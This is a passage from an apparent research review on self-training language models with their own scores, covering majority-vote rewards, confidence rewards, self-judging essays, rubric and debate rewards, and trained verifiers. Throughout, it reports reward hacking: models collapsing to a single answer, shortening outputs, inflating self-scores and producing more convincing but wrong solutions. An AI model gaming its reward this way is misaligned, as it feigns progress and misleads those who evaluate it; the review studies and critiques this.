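On short trivia questions, the Wikipedia check did slightly better than the probe. The percentages for these questions leave out refusals. After training on probe-filtered text, Llama 2 was right on 64.8% of the questions it answered, up from 60.2%, but it refused to answer 61% of all the questions. Its correct answers therefore fell from 60% of all questions to about 25%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

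### Rewarding the majority answer

Most of the maths experiments use agreement among samples as the self-score, as Huang and colleagues did when they fine-tuned PaLM on majority answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, repeated this scoring throughout training. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one for that problem and 0 if it doesn't. A small reinforcement-learning update follows, and the updated model writes the solutions for the next step.

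Trained separately on each of three sets of problems, the model reached a peak accuracy about double that of the untrained model on questions from recent American maths contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC). When it was trained on 12,000 school competition problems or on 919 older AIME problems, its peak was about as high as when it was rewarded for matching the true answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training with true answers kept improving accuracy slowly. At 16 problems a step, the model hadn't yet seen every problem once when accuracy peaked. Agreement with the majority jumped just as accuracy fell, so the self-score didn't reveal the collapse. The same thing happened on the 12,000 easier problems after more than two passes through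 them.

The collapsed model wrote what looked like random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not improve.

An example shows how the rewards can lead to this collapse. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15. Of 32 solutions, 13 end in 12, 11 end in 15, and 8 end in various other numbers. Solutions ending in 12, the most common answer, get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Shafayat and colleagues compare each reward with the average of the other 31, so a solution ending in 12 has an advantage of 1 − 12/31 = 0.61, and every other solution has an advantage of −13/31 = −0.42. The update makes 12 more likely and 15 less likely, so the next vote will probably favour 12 by a larger margin.

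He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers software can check.) If *p* is the majority answer's current share, and training fully optimises the reward with a KL penalty of strength β, the new share is

*p* · e^(1/β) / (*p* · e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

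With β = 1, the share of the answer 12 would rise from 40% to 64%, 83% and 93% over three such rounds. If 15 began at 35%, its share would fall to 21%, 10% and 4%. A real update moves the shares in the same direction, but less far. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share, the model ends up giving only that answer.

If the correct answer had been the most common one at the start, the same sharpening would have raised accuracy. Suppose the model's solutions are right 45% of the time on average, and the correct answer is the most common one on 60% of the problems. Training the model until it always gives its initially most common answer would raise its accuracy from 45% to 60%. This accounts for both the early gains and their limit, which is the accuracy of the untrained model's majority votes.

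It doesn't explain the collapse, because on its own it would make accuracy level off at 60%. The collapse requires the answers to different problems to influence one another. The reward doesn't require an answer to relate to its problem, so a model that answers "1" to every problem earns the full reward of 1, while a model whose majority answers have an average share of 60% earns an average of 0.6.

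The drift probably begins on hard problems, where the model's guesses are scattered and a common guess such as 1 can lead with a small share of them. Each time it leads, the update makes the model slightly more likely to answer 1 on other problems, because the same parameters produce every answer. The guess then leads on more problems and earns more reward. A KL penalty should limit this, but Shafayat and colleagues used a weak one, with a coefficient of 0.001. The proof by He and colleagues doesn't cover this stage, because a model that now answers 1 to everything must have changed its majority answer on many problems.

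Two further experiments by Shafayat and colleagues fit this account. In the first, they used the untrained model's majority answers as labels and kept them fixed throughout training. Giving the same answer to every problem would match few of those labels, and training stayed stable, with accuracy similar to the original method's peak. In the second, they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, where the model's guesses vary less. This greatly delayed the collapse, even when they chose the problems by the size of the majority, which needs no answer key.

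R-Zero, another method from 2025, also uses majority answers as labels, but one copy of the model writes the problems and another solves them. As He and colleagues describe it, the proposer's reward is highest when the solver's confidence is close to 50%, and a penalty discourages repetition. This keeps the problems at a useful difficulty but also selects ones with doubtful labels. If majority answers were right about as often as their share of the solver's answers suggests, around half the labels on such problems would be wrong. A better solver wouldn't fix this, because the proposer would then need harder problems to bring confidence back down to 50%.

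### Rewarding confidence directly

RLSC, which Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Confidence Is All You Need*, dispenses with the vote and rewards a solution by the probability that the model gives it. The quantity to maximise is

Σ *p*(*y* | *x*)², summed over all possible responses *y*

which is the probability that two sampled responses to the same prompt are identical. It is highest when the model always gives the same response.

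Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models for only 10 or 20 steps, with 16 samples per question. The training questions came from AIME 2024, which was also one of the tests. These are the percentages of correct answers on eight benchmarks:

| Test | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| MATH-500 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 51.4 | 72.6 |
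| AMC 2023 | 34.7 | 46.2 | 45.0 | 54.7 |
| GSM8K | 73.8 | 74.6 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| Olympiad problems | 21.6 | 29.9 | 15.1 | 35.9 |
| Minerva Math | 11.4 | 26.1 | 10.7 | 32.4 |
| MMLU science | 34.1 | 48.6 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| GPQA science | 19.2 | 15.8 | 21.4 | 24.1 |

These gains are large for so little training, and I doubt they mostly reflect better reasoning. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the larger model went from 4 correct answers to 8 and the smaller one from 1 to 2. The starting scores also look too low. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1.5-billion one on Olympiad problems and Minerva Math, and Li and colleagues say the untrained model "often fails to function properly" in this kind of test. On GSM8K, where both models worked from the start, the gains were 2 points or less. Much of the improvement elsewhere could come from learning to finish a solution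 and present its answer properly.

Another doubt concerns the training rule, which gives each sampled solution a weight of *p* + α in the loss. Li and colleagues found that a small constant such as α = 0.1 improved the results. But *p*, the probability of the whole solution, is minute, as it was for the 100-token argument earlier, and maths solutions are usually longer. With α = 0.1, nearly every solution therefore has a weight of almost exactly 0.1, whether or not the model was relatively confident in it, so the reward contains almost no information about which solution is better.

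Li and colleagues plot the change in the model's confidence but report no average. They also found that the trained models wrote shorter solutions, which they took as a sign of more efficient reasoning. But when He and colleagues trained a different Qwen model on the same reward for longer, its responses became too short and its accuracy fell. Shorter text tends to have a higher likelihood, so the shorter solutions may just be another way to raise the score.

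### Gains from random rewards

If a nearly uniform reward can produce large gains, a random one might too. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that both Shafayat and colleagues and Li and colleagues used. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, reports that random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Rewarding correct answers therefore added fewer than 8 points to the gain from random rewards. RLSC's gain with the same model and benchmark was 21.2 points, nearly the same as with random rewards, though the training set-ups differed.

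Random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo 2 models and made some of them worse. The Qwen model's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release. The review describes three competing explanations.

One possible explanation is clipping, the limit that standard reinforcement learning algorithms place on large changes in probability. A random reward is as likely to go to a bad solution as a good one, so its effects should cancel out on average, but clipping may leave a small net push towards whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, that may be reasoning in the style of computer code, and a push in that direction helps if such solutions are more often correct.

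Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that even rewards for wrong majority answers raised the Qwen model's score on MATH-500. On newly generated calculation problems, only rewards for correct answers steadily improved its score. The study also found that the prompt format lowered the model's score before it was trained with these rewards, so some of the apparent gain may come from adapting to the format.

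The third explanation is that strong models improve under almost any training on tasks they are already good at. Its supporters argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two types of task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of clipped random rewards mainly to a change in how varied the model's output is. Its researchers believe that Qwen2.5-Math had not seen their training problems before. If so, memorisation is a less likely explanation, but the model may still have seen the test problems.

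*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that the model and prompt can account for the results of training. The researchers trained an OLMo 2 model with coin-toss rewards on prompts made of random tokens. Some prompts also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the results differed sharply with and without it. They argue that the instruction makes the model produce maths-like behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

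RLSC can make a Qwen model answer more MATH-500 problems correctly, and that gain is real. But if random rewards produce most of the same improvement, the improvement is not evidence that the model's confidence, which serves as its self-score, tracks correctness.

The RLSC result is the least reliable, because the method was tested only on Qwen2.5-Math models, mainly on older maths benchmarks, and without a random control. Shafayat and colleagues' result is somewhat more reliable because one of their three tests was AIME 2025, where random rewards achieved little. However, their headline figure averages that test with older contests. Training with true answers also kept improving accuracy on DAPO after the majority reward had stopped working, so the content of the reward clearly mattered by then.

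Other self-training results are less open to this objection. The factuality experiments included a random filter, and the probe beat it in every row of the results. Pang and colleagues found that training a small model on its yes-or-no verdicts raised its accuracy, but training it on its majority answers lowered it, so not every reward helped that model.

### How far training without labels can go

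By 2026, researchers were asking whether these early gains continue with more training. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five self-generated rewards, including the majority vote and RLSC's probability. They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Early on, training with the majority vote as the reward matched or beat training with true answers. But nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even with the most stable combination they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

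The five rewards failed in different ways. Accuracy fell most slowly with the majority vote and with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform. RLSC's reward led to very short answers. Two rewards based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, led to repetition, because the next token can be very predictable in repeated text.

He et al. used one of the entropy rewards to train the model on 25 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training made the model more confident in its most probable answer without changing whether that answer was right. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

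They also avoided collapse by training on very few problems. With 32 or 128 problems, accuracy stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. The results were the same in all three repetitions with 32 problems and all three with 512. This is probably because the model soon settles on one answer to each problem. When every sample agrees with the majority, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, so learning stops before the model can adopt a universal answer.

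Developers can use this to train a model on the questions they want answered, without knowing the answers. Shafayat and colleagues did so with the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and saw no collapse. But the gain over taking a majority vote among the original model's answers was modest, and voting requires no training.

He et al. chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. They conclude that sharpening can help on other problems where the model's confidence is better founded. That may be right, but the result looks less encouraging alongside the random-reward studies. A developer could see test accuracy rise while every reward in training was going to a wrong answer.

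How long a model stays stable depends heavily on its starting point. With the majority reward, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model that had already been trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that stayed stable longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the step at which a model collapses as a low-compute test of whether it is worth training. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, which seems to require one.

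They regard collapse as a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. Their experiments make this plausible for rewards that measure only agreement or confidence, but they did nearly all the tuning on one 1.7-billion-parameter model, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. A larger model that is right more often might train for much longer before collapsing.

He and colleagues had more success with a score based on validity. They trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 puzzles from the game Countdown, in which a player combines a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Each model judged whether its own expressions were correct. Both did much better than with an entropy reward. The judge's accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model began to produce expressions that the judge wrongly accepted, but it recovered and stayed above 50%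 while true performance kept rising. A version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to follow instructions went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to more than 80%.

The untuned version of that model improved with only one of the two judging prompts. He and colleagues class this as an external reward because checking a sum is much easier than finding one, but the verdicts still came from the model. Song and colleagues found with sudoku that a model can be a poor judge even when answers are easy to check.

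## Does validity improve where only people can judge?

A Countdown expression can be checked with a few seconds of arithmetic, but careful readers have to judge whether an argument for free buses is valid. To test self-training directly on this kind of output, a developer would have a model score the validity of its own arguments, hypotheses or critiques, then train it on the ones it scored highest. People would rate the validity of outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

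No published study appears to train a language model on its own validity estimates and then have people judge the validity of its output. The closest studies leave out the human raters, the training or the self-scoring, or have people judge something other than validity.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a Gemma model on its own verdicts about its moral arguments, but nobody rated the arguments it wrote. The researchers tested its moral judgement instead. In ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options changed the model's choice 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. When people described a personal conflict, however, the model accepted their framing slightly more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%). In 44% of conflicts, about as often as before, it sided with the narrator whichever side told the story.

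The judge's close agreement with crowd raters may also be weak evidence of how well it judged these arguments. Before training, it picked the better of two human-written arguments 93% of the time when people strongly preferred one, but only 55% of the time when they were nearly indifferent. Eight arguments by one model about one dilemma are probably similar in quality, so the judge's accuracy during training may have been closer to 55%.

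The judge also behaved differently on the model's own text. On human-written arguments, its overall verdict agreed most often with its verdict on rhetoric. On the model's own arguments, its overall verdict agreed least often with rhetoric and most often with dialectic, which is how well an argument helps to resolve a disagreement. Testing a judge on human-written arguments therefore doesn't show what it will reward when the model trains on its own.

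### People preferred a self-trained model

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared the general quality of a model's responses before and after self-training, not their validity specifically. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to score a response. A model wrote the scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked responses in the same order as people had.

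The self-training then began. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and scored each one from 0 to 5 three times. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and trained the model with DPO. They did this twice, with 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. (They describe three iterations, but the first is the training on human-written responses.)

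The scoring prompt awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. None depends directly on whether the response is true or its reasoning is sound, so the self-score is only loosely an estimate of validity.

The model's scores agreed more closely with human rankings after training, but most of the improvement came before self-training. A model trained only on the human-written responses ordered 65.1% of pairs the way people did. Adding the human-filtered scoring examples raised this by 13.6 points to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%, a further gain of 3.0 points. This test also used responses written by people.

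For the human evaluation, the authors compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which. Three authors judged each pair, and the majority decided. GPT-4 made the same comparison on 256 prompts. Every comparison was against the model trained only on human-written responses, and the table leaves out ties.

| Model | Authors: wins | Authors: losses | GPT-4: wins | GPT-4: losses |
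|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 28% | 46% | 30.5% | 30.9% |
| After one round | 56% | 20% | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| After two rounds | 66% | 18% | 62.5% | 9.8% |

These are large gains, and GPT-4's verdicts follow the same trend as the authors'. However, the model's average response more than doubled in length over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length correlates with estimated quality, and length may also have helped them guess which response came from the later model.

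On tests with known answers, accuracy fell over the two rounds from 60.3% to 57.7% on school maths problems, from 57.5% to 53.1% on difficult science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. It stayed at about 69% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the training prompts had little to do with these subjects, which is plausible. Still, people came to prefer the model's responses while it became slightly less accurate on most of these tests, so I wouldn't treat their preference as evidence of greater validity.

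Yuan and colleagues also tried training only on high-scoring responses, as in the bus example, but it didn't help. The model improved only when it was trained on the low-scoring responses as well.

Even this loop used a lot of human input. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that many self-trained judges still rely on initial supervised training, human-written prompts or human-designed judging formats. Prompt wording made a large difference to the model trained only on human-written responses, which agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with one prompt but 26.6% with another for the same 5-point scale.

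A related method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces human preference labels with a model's. *RLAIF* (Harrison Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares it with training on human feedback. RLAIF can match or beat human feedback when the scoring model and the trained model are of comparable size, according to *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025). If so, a scoring model can be useful without being larger than the model it helps train. But two models of the same size can make different mistakes, and Lee and colleagues mainly used the AI labels to train a separate, fixed reward model. Their comparison also concerns which responses people prefer, so it has the same limitation as Yuan and colleagues' comparison.

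### Essays that the model revised for itself

A model's scores may agree with human ratings at first, then stop agreeing as the model optimizes for higher scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this with college application essays and paid human raters. They didn't train the model, so only the essays could improve.

The experiment started with 23 essays written by people. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave it an overall score, and suggested changes. A second copy, the author, rewrote the essay in response. Each essay went through five revisions. Both copies had the same human-written scoring guide. The judge and the author could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations per essay, so GPT-3.5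 and GPT-4 each produced 92 chains of revised essays.

The researchers hired 23 people who had humanities degrees or taught humanities. Each essay had three raters, who all used the same guide, and nobody rated two essays from the same chain.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell at the last revision. GPT-4 also scored essays too high, but the effect was weaker. Human ratings of its essays lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds and then rose later. A more capable model may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish that.

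For GPT-3.5, conventions (grammar and punctuation) was the only item on which the human and model scores both kept rising. On depth, details and style, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few revisions. The difference makes sense because grammar has rules that a model can apply and a reader can check.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge misread the scoring guide in the same way because they are the same model. Their own control casts some doubt on this. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If shared weights were enough to cause the inflation, those scores should have been inflated too, so the conversation itself seems to have mattered more.

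The results varied with how much of the conversation each copy saw, which supports this. The scores diverged when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and diverged more when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 starting essays, the test could easily have missed a real gap.

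In a self-training loop, the model usually scores each candidate in a fresh prompt, so the essay result doesn't apply directly. A developer who lets a model revise its work in one long conversation has more reason to worry, and could at least have a new copy score the final version. But the fresh judge in this study had no influence on the essays. If a loop selects outputs that the fresh judge scores highly, those scores may become inflated too.

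No direct replication seems to have appeared. Pan and colleagues describe two similar studies from the same year. In one, a model rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, and they became more toxic. In the other, a model's scores for its own work became more inflated as it revised, but only one experiment used human judgement, from a single person. *Review Arcade* (2026) uses a similar process to test whether authors can game automated reviews of scientific papers. One model reviews a paper and another edits it in response, over several rounds.

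### Mistakes that the writer and judge share

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows what can happen when training does select for the judge's approval. Gemma 3 12B received a reward when it judged its own solutions to school maths problems to be correct. These problems have an answer key, so it is possible to identify wrong solutions that the model judged correct.

Before training, the model accepted 65% of its solutions, although only 24% were correct. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the share it accepted rose to between 81% and 86% in three runs and fell to 60% and 64% in the other two. The share of correct solutions stayed between 23% and 25% in every run.

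The researchers showed some of the solutions to a different judge, Qwen3-4B. Before Gemma was trained, Qwen accepted 34.5% of Gemma's wrong solutions. After training, Qwen accepted 62% and 64% in two of the runs where Gemma's own approval rose, and 31% in a run where it fell. So in those first two runs, training had made the wrong solutions more convincing to another company's model as well as to Gemma.

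This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a second model in place of human raters. If the free-bus arguments became more convincing in the same way, both judges' scores would rise, with no answer key to reveal the mistake. Agreement between two models is better evidence than one model's self-score, but the two models may have learned to rely on the same signs of quality. The new arguments might also mislead human raters.

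### Debates scored by another model

Bricman and colleagues trained a model called DebateGPT to argue against itself. They used an algorithm called ArgRank, rather than a score from the model, to determine which side was winning.

ArgRank uses a separate model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement supports or contradicts another. This model scores every ordered pair of statements in a debate from 0 (a strong attack) to 1 (strong support). ArgRank then applies PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, so a statement ranks highly if other high-ranking statements support it, just as a web page does if other high-ranking pages link to it. Each side's score is the average rank of its statements, rescaled so that the scores of all sides add up to 1.

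DebateGPT writes the statements for every side. After each batch of debates, the researchers update it to make high-scoring statements more likely, then generate more debates with the updated model. This is a self-training loop, except that the scores depend on human judgement. The inference model that assigns them learned from hundreds of thousands of pairs of statements labelled by people.

The score is also an imperfect measure of validity. Since the scores add up to 1, one side can win just because the other is worse. A group of false statements that support one another can also rank well. Bricman and colleagues try to limit this by adding statements of fact that belong to neither side, so that a side loses support if it contradicts them. They expect DebateGPT to become skilled at motivated reasoning, arguing for whichever side it is given, but hope that the better position will win when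 both sides argue equally well.

They tested the inference model, ArgRank and DebateGPT separately, and report finding fundamental issues as well as room for improvement. These tests can't show whether self-scores improve validity, because DebateGPT never scores its own statements.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) offers some evidence that debate favours the better position. The researchers trained a model to win debates about the answers to reading-comprehension questions. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became more accurate. However, the judge was a separately trained model, and the 433 test questions had known answers. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would judge more accurately, or whether debate would help with questions that have no agreed answer.

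### Scoring against written criteria

Another approach is to give the judge a rubric, a list of specific things a good response should do. The judge then decides whether a response meets each criterion, which is usually easier than deciding how good the response is overall.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts compared research plans written by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training with such rewards. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of judgements. When the experts were unanimous, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice. The model's average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10 after training.

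This is the most encouraging human evaluation among the related studies, because the raters were experts and the plans required reasoning. But a research plan can be useful without being a valid argument. The rubrics also list what the judge should look for in each plan, so the result doesn't show what a model could achieve using only its own concept of validity.

Ye and colleagues used rubrics to train a model on its own scores. Their prompts came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics based on physicians' annotations. Qwen3-32B wrote four responses to each prompt and then judged whether each response met each criterion, with an average of 11 criteria per prompt. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, limited to between 0 and 1. For example, if the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, with a penalty of 4 for a dangerous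 recommendation, a response that meets the first two criteria but makes the dangerous recommendation scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4.

Before training, the model scored its own responses higher than GPT-4.1 did, with an average of 0.288 compared with 0.147 on the 1,000 hardest conversations. Of the judges tested, GPT-4.1 agreed best with physicians, at 0.709 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, but Qwen was close at 0.670.

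The researchers trained on 4,000 easier conversations and used GPT-4.1 to score responses to the hard ones.

| Model | Score on hard conversations |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen copy of Qwen as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as judge, lower grading temperature | 0.486 |
| Trained with itself as judge, higher grading temperature | 0.500 |

GPT-4.1's scores weren't used in this training, so the gains aren't just inflated self-scores. They are also too large to be explained by small differences between judges. The judge that changed with the model did better than the frozen one, which is some evidence against the worry that a changing judge will become too lenient. The best score is higher than GPT-5's 0.462, but Qwen was trained on 4,000 conversations from the same benchmark.

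No physicians rated the trained model's responses. This matters because the responses became much longer during training, and Ye and colleagues found them less concise, clear and readable. A longer response has more chances to meet each criterion, so additions that a patient or physician would find unhelpful can still raise its rubric score. The physicians' annotations also supply much of the judgement that a self-score would otherwise provide. The researchers got smaller gains when they used synthetic training data instead.

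*CogEvol* (2026) compares a training reward with human ratings more directly. People rated 128 model-generated educational web pages for design, interactivity, teaching value and scientific correctness combined. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average human rating was 0.25 and the average reward was 0.54. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.75. This correlation may overstate the agreement, because the pages came from a weak model and a much stronger one, which makes them easier to rank.

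The disagreement went the other way for some pages that failed completely. People gave them partial credit for the parts that worked, while an automatic rule gave them zero. The human rating measures something different from whether the page works, which doesn't necessarily make it wrong. The comparison also covers only one point in development, so it doesn't show whether human ratings of one model's pages rose with training.

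### A rising score and a falling reference

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, followed two judges throughout the training of models that write short stories. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reference judge, to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. It was right 79% of the time on stories it hadn't seen. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges, and used the smaller judges' preferences to train the story-writing models.

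The training judge and the reference judge diverged most clearly when the writer and the training judge had 4 billion parameters each and the training judge reasoned before giving a verdict. Elo ratings summarise each judge's comparisons, with a 400-point lead meaning expected odds of 10 to 1. Between steps 320 and 460 of training, the writer's rating from the training judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 502. At those ratings, the training judge would be expected to prefer the later version's stories about 72% of the time, and the reference judge would be expected to prefer the earlier version's about 85% of the time.

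Raychev and colleagues warn that this is a disagreement between two learned judges and doesn't show that people would rate the later stories lower. The reference judge was trained on votes on human-written stories, so its ratings of model-written ones may be unreliable. The size of the fall is also uncertain. Step 320 was the writer's peak, and its reference rating dropped from 577 to 502 in the last ten steps alone, so some of the difference could be noise.

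The researchers trained the judge separately from the writer, so it wasn't scoring its own stories. The closest thing to a self-score came from the runs that used an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, because the writer started as the same model. In those runs, the reference judge's rating of the writer peaked at 476 when the Qwen judge answered immediately and 542 when it reasoned first. With trained judges, the peaks were 961 and 803. Training the judge on labels derived from human votes therefore made it much more useful, at least as measured by a reference judge that had learned from the same kind of votes.

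Training with a more accurate judge didn't always produce a better writer. At every size tested, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference judge more often on human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, judges that answered immediately produced writers with a higher peak rating. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Even within a single judge's training, though, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

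The stories the reference judge rated highest also had faults. In one set of top-rated stories, 94% began with the same line. A person who read several of them would notice immediately, but a judge that sees only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt, cannot detect the repetition. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen model compare top-rated stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from the immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. They did not have people read the stories.

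## What keeps self-scores tied to validity?

In several of the experiments described so far, a model's scores kept rising after its output had stopped improving. One easy precaution is to have the model score each candidate in a fresh prompt, without the conversation that produced it. Stronger remedies add information that the model's own scores lack, such as the expert ratings that made Qwen a better judge of philosophical critiques. Researchers have also used worked solutions, other models and software that checks logic.

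### Training a verifier on worked solutions

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, studied a loop in which Qwen3-8B serves as both generator and verifier. The generator proposes a solution to a problem, and the verifier accepts it or rejects it with an explanation. After a rejection the generator tries again, for up to 20 rounds. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout the loop. With an untrained verifier, scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stagnated, much as in the essays that GPT-3.5 revised for itself.

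Training with a known answer can teach a verifier that a solution is wrong, but not where the mistake is. The model finds mistakes more easily when it can compare a solution with a correct one, so the researchers use these comparisons to train the verifier.

1. The generator writes a solution to a training problem.
2. The verifier reads the problem and the solution, then writes a verdict and an explanation.
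3. A second copy of the model, the teacher, also reads a correct reference solution.
4. Training moves the verifier's token probabilities towards those that the teacher gives for the same text.

The verifier also receives a reward when its verdict matches the answer key. Nobody has to grade its explanations, but every training problem needs a known answer and a worked solution. After training, the verifier works without either.

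The researchers tested this on competition problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts. After the last round, 20.6% of solutions were correct with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On problems the model had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5% with the trained verifier. The rough doubling of accuracy claimed in the abstract probably refers to this second group, since accuracy on the first rose by only a third. The effect was much larger on the hardest science questions, where accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one.

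When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained one accepted were about three to five times as likely to be correct. Training also improved the verifier's explanations. In one test, the researchers replaced all verdicts with the true ones and varied only the explanations. The trained verifier's explanations raised accuracy by 3.2 points more than the untrained one's did.

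Two simpler kinds of training did worse. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped a little, and fine-tuning it on explanations written by the teacher didn't help. According to the researchers, fine-tuning failed because the verifier had practised only on the teacher's text, so it went wrong once its own text began to differ.

Wu and Raghunathan then also trained the generator, putting the verifier's feedback in its prompt and rewarding it for reaching the known answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already stopped improving this generator. The new training raised its first-attempt accuracy from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest.

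In another version, the generator wrote its own feedback without reference solutions. First-attempt accuracy on the two groups together still rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% for the version with the trained verifier. This suggests that self-assessment is safer as feedback in the prompt than as the reward. Here the reward came from the answer key, so bad criticism could waste an attempt but could not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

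The method would be hard to apply to the free-bus arguments. Two good arguments for free buses may share no steps, so a teacher that compares one with the other could mark a sound argument as flawed. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether their approach extends beyond maths and science.

### Using a trained judge as the reward

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) first train a language model to judge answers on tasks where software can check its verdicts. The judge then reasons about several answers to the same prompt and compares them. Its verdicts become the reward for another model.

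A judge trained on responses from the model it would later score worked better than one trained on other responses. It also beat GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that the researchers prompted to judge but did not train for the task. This fits the evidence from the moral-argument experiment that a judge can behave differently on human-written text than on the text it scores during training.

The researchers report that this method beat conventional reward models and direct checks against known answers on maths, physics and instruction following, the last of which has no answer key. So some of what a judge learns on checkable tasks may carry over to tasks that software can't check. But a developer scoring arguments would need the judge to assess whether reasoning is valid, which is different from assessing whether a response follows instructions.

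Even with an answer key, a grader needs a reliable way to compare answers, because the same matrix or equation can be written in many forms. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which a standard answer-matching program disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model. Human reviewers found that o3 was right in 94% of them.

### Expert scores for proofs

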